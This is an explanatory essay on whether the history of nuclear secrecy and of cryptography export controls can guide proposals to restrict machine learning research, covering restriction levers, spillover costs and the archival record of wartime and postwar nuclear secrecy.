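# Where nuclear and cryptography precedents fail as guides to restricting machine learning

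## What a restriction on machine learning would restrict

Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. Translation programs, speech recognition, chatbots and most of what people now call artificial intelligence (AI) depend on it. Some researchers and officials want governments to restrict work in the field. Both they and their opponents argue from two earlier US attempts to control knowledge: secrecy around nuclear science from the 1940s, and controls on cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, from the 1970s to 2000. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines both cases, partly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in the same way. For example, Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, had suggested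 a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

"Restrict" covers several quite different acts, though, and to tell them apart one has to know roughly how a model comes into being.

### How a model is made

Most leading models today are neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function made of layers of simple units, with a number, called a weight, on each connection between units. The weights are arbitrary at the start of training, so the output is nonsense. The training program feeds in an example, such as a sentence with its last word missing, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After billions or trillions of examples the outputs are useful, although no programmer has written a rule for producing them.

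The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect text, images or other data and remove duplicates and harmful material. Pre-training, the first round of training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model by training it on smaller sets of chosen examples, or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

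A model needs data, a method and compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run it. The method consists of the layout of the network, the rule for adjusting the weights and the order of the steps. Researchers keep improving algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a method gets out of a given amount of compute. A limit on chips alone would therefore not stop models from becoming more capable.

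Training a model produces a file of weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, and copying the file costs almost nothing, however much the training cost. Some developers release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Others keep the file on their own servers and only answer customers' queries, but some of the model's capability can still be copied through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Researchers have tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Most of the dispute over restriction concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time.

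### Five things a government can restrict

A government can restrict the publishing of results through prepublication review. A doctoral student who has found a cheaper way to train models would then have to send the paper to an agency before posting it online, and wait in case the agency objected. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung et al., 2021), a catalogue of the US government's legal tools, lists both prepublication review and a harsher tool, the secrecy order, which forbids an inventor to disclose what is in a patent application. In 2020, 5,915 such orders were in force.

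A restriction on machine learning can apply to the research itself, whether or not anyone means to publish it. An engineer with an idea for a new training method would need a permit to try it on rented computers, or could not lawfully try it at all. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) calls the first case controlled research, which inspectors monitor, and the second banned research.

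Hardware rules could affect even a university department, which might have to register a rack of AI chips or house it in a building open to inspectors. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require a monitored building for anything above the equivalent of 16 H100s. The H100 is a common AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

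A restriction can also target a model's weights. An export rule on weights makes it an offence for a programmer to send a downloaded model to a friend abroad. Such rules can also apply to people who never hold the file. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using two models made by the AI company Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the order on June 30, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

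Finally, a government can restrict who does the work. American law already treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export", so a laboratory may be barred from showing a project's files to a Canadian engineer it has hired. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the June order extended to the company's own foreign employees. In December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping service, was considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Unlike rules about papers, rules about people cover tacit knowledge, the skill that comes with practice and that a written description does not convey.

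### The two precedents in outline

Physicists themselves began nuclear secrecy. Leo Szilard was perhaps the first to withhold a paper, in February 1940 (*Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, 2025). The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress revised in 1954, then created the category now known as Restricted Data. This is information on nuclear weapons that is "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it.

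In 1979, the director of the NSA complained publicly that openly published cryptography papers endangered the agency's mission, and a voluntary prepublication review followed in the 1980s. The US government also classed strong encryption as a munition and limited its export, but had largely dismantled these rules by 2000, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026).

### Who wants restriction, and who objects

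The people who want machine learning restricted fear different things, and their fears do not all call for the same rule.

Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, fear that people will lose control of AI. Training sets a model's weights, so nobody can give the model a particular goal by hand, and they think a system much smarter than people could well pursue goals incompatible with human survival. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI from advancing in every country, including their own, potentially for decades.

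Misuse is a narrower worry. Someone might use a capable model to mount large cyberattacks or develop a biological weapon, and it may be enough to keep certain findings and model weights from people who would misuse them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* offers the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for such restrictions.

A government may also restrict research because it fears that a rival will benefit. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that US intelligence officials worried that China could steal AI companies' progress towards breaking encryption, work that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause. A government with this fear can still want the research done, provided that it happens at home and under tight security. That is nearly the opposite of what Scher and colleagues want, although both could be called "restricting AI research".

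The objectors are largely the people the rules would bind. In November 2018 the Commerce Department asked for comments on possible export controls for a long list of technologies, including neural networks and computer vision, and received 245. Fischer and colleagues report that many researchers and companies said controls would impede the exchange of ideas, make it harder to recruit skilled people and put American firms at a disadvantage. Others think controls would be futile. The security expert Christopher Soghoian, quoted by Geo News, expects foreign companies to freely carry out whatever research Americans cannot. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, Geller (2026) reports that industry and independent experts insist research controls would themselves damage national security. Rules against publishing also face a constitutional objection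 because they restrict speech.

Some objectors accept restriction in principle. Anthropic complied with the June order under protest, and said in the same statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair statutory process.

### Spillover costs

Spillover is harm that a restriction does to work, people or products outside its target, so whether a loss counts as spillover depends on what the target was. Scher offers an informal and admittedly speculative estimate that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. That would be a success for a treaty meant to stop such research, but if the penalties also reduced the number of people working on software to detect tumours, that loss would be spillover.

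The most direct harm from secrecy is the loss of criticism. Fewer people read the work, so its errors survive longer. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises an argument by Zaidi and Dafoe that secrecy can severely damage an organisation's deliberation, and with it the trust that cooperation needs. Secrecy also leads to duplicated work, because two laboratories that cannot read each other's papers will both run the same failed experiment.

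A chilling effect occurs when people abandon lawful work because they fear it is illegal or cannot tell whether it is. A vague rule can deter more lawful work than a severe one, because a statistician who does not know what the rule prohibits will avoid anything close to it. Some researchers will leave for another field or another country. Fischer and colleagues thought a born-secret rule for AI might lead whole companies to consider leaving the United States.

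Restrictions also burden the public. Civilian products get weaker when their makers are barred from using the best available method or outsiders are barred from testing them, and some uses are never developed. Scher and colleagues concede that their own treaty would forgo beneficial AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they accept this because they think the alternative is worse.

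### Secrecy is not prohibition

Secrecy hides the work from outsiders but lets it continue, whereas prohibition stops it, so most forms of spillover differ between the two.

| Spillover cost | Under secrecy | Under prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Lost criticism | Errors persist in work that continues | Little work remains to criticise, but neighbouring fields lose its results |
| Duplicated work | Teams unknowingly repeat each other | Rare, except among covert projects |
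| Chilling effect | People avoid topics close to the secret | People avoid topics close to the ban |
| Departure of researchers | Those without clearance leave | Specialists change field, or move to a country without the ban |
| Weaker civilian products | The better method exists, but companies cannot use it | Nobody develops the better method |
| Forgone uses | The public goes without; the government may not | Everyone goes without |

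The same law can keep some scientists' research secret and come close to banning it for others. After 1946, physicists in government laboratories continued their work in secret, while privately sponsored research on nuclear weapons was classified from the moment it was created and belonged to the government. This was close to a ban for scientists outside the laboratories who had no clearance.

Many arguments from the precedents fail to distinguish between stopping knowledge from spreading and stopping the work that produces it. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from the history of the bomb that key ideas would leak even from an AI project as well guarded as Los Alamos, the wartime weapons laboratory, and that rivals would stay close behind. This is a good reason to doubt any plan that relies on building powerful AI in secret,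 but it is much weaker evidence against a halt, since ideas can leak only from a project that somebody is running. The same distinction applies to cryptography. *Sovereign by necessity?* attributes the failure of the export controls to academic publication and open-source software, which spread knowledge that cryptographers remained free to produce.

The failure particular to a prohibition is covert work, for which Scher lists 28 possible remedies, from rewards for whistleblowers to inspections at short notice. Confusing a ban on research with a rule on publication can also help opponents of restriction. They can list the medicines and tools that a research ban would prevent and present them as losses from a publication rule, even though that rule would let companies go on building and selling as before.

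Even an argument that distinguishes secrecy from prohibition may fail if machine learning differs from nuclear science and cryptography in the facts that decided those cases. Critics of the comparison claim four such differences. Machine learning is already widely published, in papers and in models that anyone can download. Companies do most of the leading research, with private money. Its scarce input is compute, whereas nuclear weapons require fissile material, which is enriched uranium or plutonium. And its methods overlap with ordinary statistics and software, so a rule restricting machine learning may also restrict them.

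## When a lesson from one technology holds for another

Any two technologies differ in many ways, but a difference undermines a comparison only if it removes the reason a control worked or failed for the first technology.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an analogical argument as one that cites accepted similarities between two systems in support of some further similarity. In disputes over technology policy, the argument usually takes this form:

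1. Control X had effect Y in case A.
2. Case B resembles case A.
3. Therefore control X will have effect Y in case B.

It is never certain that a lesson from one technology holds for another that resembles it, mostly because "resembles" is vague. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) lists ten features that nuclear weapons and AI share, including catastrophic risk and military applications, and ten that only AI has, including private leadership and falling costs. A government can't tell from these counts whether inspections, for example, would work on AI.

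When two technologies are similarly dangerous, that is a reason to want controls on both, but it isn't evidence that a control that worked on one would work on the other. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) likens AI to nuclear technology in its consequences, since failures of either could be catastrophic and irreversible, but adds that AI models spread cheaply once someone releases the weights.

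### The supporting-condition test

Development economists face the same problem when a programme succeeds in one country and another government wants to copy it. The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright describes this as a general problem in *Will This Policy Work for You?*. In *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013), she argues that a policy's result in one place is evidence for a result in another only if the policy can play the same causal role in both places and the second place has all the support factors the policy needs. A speed limit that cut deaths on one road will do little on another where nobody enforces it, even if the two roads look alike.

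The same check works for historical precedents. A lesson from a precedent is a claim that a control caused an effect. Its supporting conditions are the facts about the precedent without which the effect would not have followed. If all of them are also present in machine learning, the lesson carries over. If some are weaker, it may carry over in part, perhaps for a shorter time or for fewer secrets. If one is missing and nothing else replaces it, the lesson misleads.

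Critics of a precedent have to meet the same standard. The fact that AI is software and a bomb is not counts against a particular lesson only if that lesson depended on the bomb being a physical object.

### A worked example: "secrecy delays rivals"

The claim that nuclear secrecy delayed America's rivals, and that secrecy about machine learning would do the same, depends on at least three conditions. Rivals must be unable to discover the secret soon on their own, the holder must be able to keep it, and a lack of knowledge must be what holds the rivals back.

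| Supporting condition | Nuclear weapons, 1940s | Encryption, from the 1970s | Frontier machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals cannot soon find it themselves | In part: the basic physics was public, but building a bomb took a large programme | No: academics outside the secret agencies invented public-key cryptography | Seldom: many firms in several countries do similar work, though one may hold an unpublished method |
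| The secret stays in | No: Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme | No: determined users still obtained strong encryption | Uncertain for unreleased weights; impossible for released ones |
| Knowledge is what rivals lack | In part: they also needed fissile material | Largely: ordinary computers can run the software | In part: training needs much compute, but a thief who takes the weights can skip the training |

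Even the nuclear case supports the lesson less than people who cite it tend to assume. Vermeer recounts that some US policymakers expected to keep their monopoly indefinitely, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. Dedicated research could have produced the bomb without espionage. A rival also had to produce uranium or plutonium, so some of the four years would have passed even if the Americans had published everything. Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that a 2015 study by Grace found Szilard's campaign for secrecy had limited or ambiguous success at best.

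The lesson that secrecy delays rivals partly holds for machine learning. A company that guards a new training method or a file of weights will keep its lead until somebody leaks or rediscovers the secret. But a leak of weights would do more damage than a leak of a bomb design, because the weights are the finished product, while anyone who receives a bomb design still has to make the plutonium. The lesson is misleading for the field as a whole because so much of the knowledge is already outside any one organisation.

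A precedent can also depend on a condition that people who cite it leave out. The National Interest (2025) argues that the Manhattan Project resulted from decades of public investment in basic science and openness among allies, especially Britain, rather than from three years' work. The project is therefore evidence that secret research can move fast when it starts from a large body of open research. Machine learning has such a body of research today, but a long period of secrecy would add little to it.

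### What carries over when the policy does not

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. They cover the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Her main finding is that many of the works draw lessons that do not depend on the two technologies being closely alike, and do not propose copying a nuclear policy.

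Some researchers borrow concepts from work on earlier technologies and apply them to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction, the doctrine that a nuclear power will not attack a rival able to destroy it in return. In their version, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", states deter one another from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to attack a rival's AI infrastructure. Stafford and colleagues combined the theories of arms races and patent races, and found that spending on safety can raise the risk by encouraging developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Borrowing a concept in this way doesn't require particular conditions to hold for AI unless someone uses the concept to predict what a policy will do.

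Boudreaux draws a warning from the Baruch Plan, a proposal the United States made to the United Nations after the Second World War to put dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international organisation. On his account, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. He concludes that rivals will not think an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. This warning transfers well to AI, because a policy needs all its supporting conditions to succeed, and lacking just one can be enough to make it fail. But the warning also depends on conditions, and would not apply if no country had a clear lead to lock in.

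Copying a policy from one technology to another is harder than drawing a lesson from it, because the policy may depend on conditions that the second technology lacks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency to certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and an agreement under which countries without certification could not import advanced chips. Its model is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. According to Boudreaux, that treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw a benefit in stopping further spread. An AI version would need a similar shared interest, as well as a controllable supply of chips.

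Hatz also credits nuclear history with making radical proposals respectable. In the 1940s, officials seriously discussed handing the most dangerous technology in the world to an international body, so a similar idea for AI can at least be discussed. But the 1940s proposal failed, and the fact that officials discussed it is no evidence that a similar one would work for AI.

Her review included only works that engage with a nuclear case and make recommendations about AI, which tends to leave out people who considered the analogy and gave it up. The review is therefore better evidence of how the comparison can be useful than of how often it has misled people.

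There are several nuclear precedents, and people choose among them. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security centre at Stanford, compares AI with nuclear winter rather than with the immediate effects of nuclear war. Opponents of regulation can cite nuclear power. *Radical Optionality* notes that calls to regulate speculative AI risks can look like the calls to regulate nuclear energy, which arguably deprived the world of cheap, clean electricity.

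### Vermeer's four technologies

Vermeer widened the comparison to four technologies and sorted them by the characteristics he thought most relevant to governing them. A "dual-use" technology has both civilian and military applications.

| Technology | Dangerous to safety or security? | Dual use? | Hard for new developers to enter? | Physical assets that governments can control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
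| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less and less | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The entries for genetic engineering describe the period of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on safety rules for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms.

Vermeer thinks the right model for governing AI depends on how AI develops. If AI is dangerous, expensive and tied to hardware that governments can monitor, elements of nuclear governance may fit. If the risks are minimal, governments could leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. The hard case is AI that is dangerous but cheap to develop. Vermeer advises governments not to clamp down on it as the United States did on encryption, though they would be tempted to.

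His reason is that export controls on encryption had no physical object to restrict. They probably limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but failed to keep it from the determined users who most worried the security agencies. Meanwhile, American companies lost sales and ordinary users got weaker protection. He therefore distrusts any scheme that relies heavily on stopping the distribution of software or model weights, or that sets national security against economic strength.

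For AI that is cheap and dangerous, Vermeer prefers the model of genetic engineering, in which trusted scientific bodies help researchers agree on rules. His own account gives reasons to doubt this. He attributes Asilomar's success to a fairly small community that broadly agreed about the risks. He says AI researchers have no such agreement, and concedes that consensus may be out of reach. It also helped that genetic engineers work with cell cultures and patients, which existing laws already cover. With cheap and dangerous AI, governments may have no hardware they can effectively control.

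### The critics, premise by premise

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues against using nuclear-style controls to stop capable AI from spreading. The case depends on three premises, some more than others.

AI is far more general than nuclear fission. The most important geopolitical use of fission is the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, while AI has uses in every sector. A rule aimed at AI weapons would therefore also restrict a great deal of civilian work, though it doesn't follow that the rule would fail.

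Their premise about "excludable" inputs does bear on failure. An input is excludable if its owners can keep others from getting it. Horowitz and Kahn describe the non-proliferation regime as an export cartel for nuclear materials, and a cartel works only while its members control something that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. They argue that AI has no such input, not even chips, the nearest equivalent. If they are right about chips, this premise alone is enough to defeat the lesson. They accept that export controls can cause delay, so their argument is much stronger against trying to restrict the technology permanently than against trying to slow its spread.

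Horowitz and Kahn also argue that a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and that even a crude one changes its position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. Keeping a country from its first bomb is therefore a complete success, but a country that cannot get the best AI model can still do a lot with the next best. They allow one exception, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which might give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Many advocates of a halt fear superintelligence most, so the premise that AI's value rises gradually will not persuade them.

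Horowitz and Kahn recommend other precedents instead of nuclear ones, including the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. These need the same test. For example, an aviation authority can ground an unsafe aircraft, but nobody can recall a machine learning model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of AI companies, who make individual decisions to release models that could eventually harm millions, to an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. She finds the analogy helpful to that extent, because it draws attention to the danger of giving one person so much responsibility. The analogy is weaker for what happens after the decision. A launch kills directly, within half an hour, while a released model does harm later, through the people who misuse it. Requiring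 a second person's approval might suit both decisions, but for AI somebody would still have to deal with what users do after the release.

Other critics object to the Manhattan Project as a model. Lawfare describes it as a classified, military-led effort with a single use. The South China Morning Post contrasts a state that owned its bomb programme with one that is now a "mere tenant" of technology companies. The economic historian Adam Tooze, in *Against historic normalization*, reports a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, whereas halting AI might. The remark bears on whether a government would dare to order a halt, but not on whether the halt would work technically.

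### Who drew the line between peaceful and dangerous uses?

Klyman and Piliero also object that nuclear technology has "hard lines" between peaceful and military use and AI has none. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, so it can accept reactors and promise to do neither. But an AI system that helps a chemist design a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

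Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, replies in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons arose from opposing views of where the line lay. Governments and experts set the thresholds through political, legal and technical negotiation, and they adopted the instruments that states would accept rather than the most foolproof ones. Because the nuclear line was once blurred too, AI's blurred line is less of a difference than the critics suppose.

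This answers the claim that AI is ungovernable because it has no natural boundary, but a narrower objection remains. Once negotiators had agreed on an enrichment limit, inspectors could measure the uranium. An AI agreement would also need something to measure, but a drug-design model and a weapon-design model may be the same file. This is partly why the treaty proposals described earlier set their thresholds in numbers of chips.

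### One history, without a control group

All these arguments rest on very few cases. Hatz cites Ord's warning that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe's warning that the nuclear age is a sample of one whose record may be biased. For example, we can't observe how much sooner other countries would have built the bomb without the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

The gap between an old forecast and the outcome does not measure the effect of non-proliferation policy, because the forecast may have been wrong. President Kennedy warned that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and Vermeer counts only ten that have ever acquired them, although dozens could have. A single policy can also have opposing effects. The Atoms for Peace programme of the 1950s, which shared civilian nuclear technology, probably sped up the spread of weapons, but it also produced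 much of the system that now restrains it.

Cryptography is of limited use as a second precedent because, in Vermeer's table, it differs from nuclear technology in both the barriers to development and the presence of controllable physical assets. If control worked better for one than for the other, comparing them cannot show which of these differences was responsible.

Changes within a single case are more informative because more stays the same. Vermeer reports that encryption controls had some success while academics and companies accepted the security agencies' concerns, but broke down after commercial use grew and that agreement ended. The country and the agency were the same throughout, so the loss of agreement is a plausible cause, although the internet spread in the same years. Historians can also look for direct evidence of a control's effects, such as a withdrawn paper or a sale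 lost to a foreign competitor. This evidence will undercount chilling effects, because research that nobody began leaves few records.

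## What nuclear secrecy cost open research, and why

Academics were the first to withhold nuclear papers, and their letters and telegrams arguing about it survive. The historian Spencer Weart used their archives to reconstruct the dispute in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), so its costs are easier to trace than most.

### Physicists censor themselves, 1939–1940

In January 1939 news reached New York that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions for more than five years. If each split released two or more neutrons, these could split further nuclei, and the energy would grow explosively. Only a few laboratories could test this, and Szilard wanted them to keep the answer from Germany. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might later cable a proposal for secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's team published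 its finding that fission releases neutrons.

At the end of March Szilard's friends proposed that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed. Enrico Fermi, who was doing similar experiments at Columbia University, thought publication basic to scientific morality but deferred to the majority. Joliot refused. His team doubted that everyone would honour a pact proposed by two refugees, feared losing funds for work on nuclear power, and had read a mistaken news report that Americans had already published. On April 22 *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official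 research began.

Open science lost very little in 1939, because the American papers came out only a few weeks late. The losses began in 1940. In February, Szilard withheld a paper on reactors and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper that, without his realising it, described the easiest route to a bomb, which was to make a new element, plutonium, in a reactor. In June the *Physical Review* printed a letter on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government involvement.

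Breit expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates. Szilard had also suggested a fund to compensate young physicists, who needed publications to build a reputation. A review in Inference (2021) of *Restricted Data*, Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, recounts that the discoverers of plutonium submitted two letters to the *Physical Review* after their success in December 1940, but readers did not see the details until after the war. APS News (2024) describes an April 1946 letter in which the army, now wanting to ease its restrictions, asked the journal to release withheld research. The loss to open science in this case is clear and well documented, since the discovery of an element went unpublished for about five years.

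TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was open. The drop is a poor measure of how much nuclear secrecy reduced open research, since many physicists had left for other war work, such as radar.

The secrecy that kept a measurement of carbon from German physicists also kept it from British scientists, who needed it too. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them, and Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbed very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but complied when George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked too. German physicists measured carbon wrongly, gave up on it and depended on heavy water, which they never had enough of. This is the best evidence that the physicists' censorship worked, and Bensinger (2015),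 in *New report*, gives Grace's judgement that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project. But British scientists had made the same mistake about carbon. According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, they learned of it only when the Americans told them later. An open paper would have corrected the mistake in both countries.

### What a rival can learn from silence

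The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the gap that censorship had left in physics journals. In recent issues he found nothing about fission, which the journals had covered extensively two years earlier. He concluded that foreign scientists were working on a bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

Flyorov's inference was correct, but it may have changed little. In a 1990 letter to Physics Today, *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, the physicist Abraham Pais cites Igor Golovin, who took part in the Soviet project and would say only that Flyorov's appeal may have played some role. By the time of the appeal, Soviet spies had supplied a British government report that judged a bomb feasible, according to a 1995 New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb*. Another review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, credits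 Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, with first drawing Stalin's attention to the foreign projects in early 1942.

The neptunium letter was in print from June 1940, but Ord found that Soviet scientists made no use of it until 1943, when espionage alerted them to plutonium. Flyorov had learned from missing papers because he knew what should have been there, but his colleagues did not yet know why the neptunium letter mattered and overlooked it.

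Ord doubts that the United States could realistically have avoided giving this signal. Censors could have made the gap less obvious by also suppressing papers in neighbouring fields, but that would have harmed open research far more.

### A published boundary, then a law

On August 12, 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released the Smyth Report, a book-length account of how it had made the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, had commissioned the report because the project's scientists would soon disperse and talk. It set out what they could discuss and made it easier to prosecute anyone who went further. The report covered reactors, plutonium and uranium enrichment, but left out implosion, the technique of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives.

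The report helped open science because civilian physicists could now teach and discuss much of what the project had learned. Wellerstein notes on his blog, also called Restricted Data, that critics at the time thought Groves had it backwards when he guarded the details and released the general picture. They argued that a rival could learn from the general picture which methods worked, and that anyone who pursued those methods would find the details.

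Removing information that had already been published may have made matters worse. The first edition of the Smyth Report mentioned that by-products of fission had nearly stopped the reactors at Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State. The edition of September 1945 omitted that sentence, but the Russian translation included it word for word. Arnold Kramish, an American physicist, concluded in 1948 that Soviet readers had compared the two editions, and Ord adds that the discrepancy alerted them to the problem. This isn't certain, because a reader of Wellerstein's blog also found the sentence in the British edition of 1945, and the translator could have taken it from there.

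Congress went much further than Groves's report. According to *Liminal 1946* (Restricted Data, 2013), a Senate committee added the Restricted Data provision to the atomic energy bill in April 1946. The best-known American plan for international control, which had leaked shortly before, relied on guarding materials and explicitly not on secrecy.

*A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) recounts how former Manhattan Project scientists warned Congress about such a law. They argued that secrecy could at best slightly impede another country and would make American science much less productive. In late 1945, nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the bomb, set out to prove the first claim by working out the bomb's design from open literature. Their manuscript became a test of how freely citizens could discuss the subject.

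The predicted loss of productivity is plausible but much harder to document than a delayed paper, because it consists largely of research that nobody began. Physicists have disagreed about the long-run damage. APS's *Secrecy and Physics* reports the complaint, associated with Glenn Seaborg, who led the team that discovered plutonium, that secrecy had "run amuck". It also reports that Steven Aftergood, a specialist in government secrecy, thought this untrue of physics at least and pointed to two decades of declassification.

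### Fusion, a secret without a weapon

Fusion joins light nuclei together, as happens in the sun and in a hydrogen bomb. In the early 1950s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each began secret research on controlling fusion to generate electricity. The American programme, Project Sherwood, stayed classified for its first six years. Although no working fusion device existed, one official reason for the secrecy, according to *Sherwood's roots*, was that such a device would emit neutrons that could turn ordinary uranium into material for bombs.

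Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953, began to loosen these rules. At the 1955 Geneva conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, Western and Soviet scientists could discuss reactors in person after almost two decades with little contact. The New York Review of Books treats those contacts as the most important result. They also show what scientists had lost to secrecy before then, although nobody can measure that loss.

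Fusion remained secret for longer. By June 1956 American researchers were holding a closed conference on it for 350 people, according to TIME's *Magnetic Bottle* (1956). That year Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb programme, lectured on Soviet fusion work to 300 physicists at Harwell, the British nuclear laboratory. ITER's *60 years ago* recounts that the audience discovered Soviet scientists had been following very similar lines of research. This is unusually direct evidence of duplicated work, because scientists who had done the similar research were there to recognise it.

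In January 1958 the British announced success with a fusion machine called Zeta, then had to withdraw the claim. ITER's *Sixty years ago* presents this as proof that fusion research needed to be done in the open. Premature claims occur in open fields too, but wider scrutiny might have caught this one before the announcement.

The United States and Britain ended fusion secrecy just before the second Geneva conference in September 1958, and the Soviet Union followed. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion* quotes Richard Post, a physicist there, as saying that secrecy ended because the problem would be long and difficult and everyone would benefit from a free flow of information. Fusion laboratories then spread through universities and national institutes, according to AIP.

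Open science therefore lost about six years of shared work on fusion, and the duplication is well documented. It is doubtful that the public lost anything, because physics was a greater obstacle to fusion power than secrecy. The Press' *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies* (1958) quotes the official warning that useful power might still take many years, and decades of open research since then have not produced a fusion power station.

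### Centrifuges and the *Progressive* case

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. The heavier atoms drift outwards, leaving gas richer in uranium-235, the kind that bombs need. Engineers in several countries gave up on the method during the war. Small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States later made it work with fairly minor changes, and Ord estimates that it is about 50 times as efficient as the alternatives. The centrifuge alarmed American officials because a centrifuge plant is smaller than the wartime plants, uses far less electricity and is easier to hide. In 1960 the United States classified further work and persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to do the same.

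Much of the harm from secrecy probably fell on companies that wanted to make cheaper reactor fuel, and on engineers outside the secret programmes who could no longer compare designs. The loss to open science is poorly documented because no withheld discovery comparable to plutonium stands out. The secret also leaked in the 1970s, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist working for a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which built a bomb programme on them. Pakistan still needed years, foreign suppliers and much tacit knowledge to turn the drawings into a working plant.

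The Restricted Data rules reached the courts in 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from interviews and unclassified sources. In March the government obtained an order stopping publication. It dropped the case in September, after a newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, and the magazine ran the article in November. The direct loss was a delay of about half a year to one article, but the court file can't show how many writers and physicists avoided the subject afterwards. Because the government withdrew, no higher court decided whether "born secret" was constitutional.

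### Secrecy inside the government

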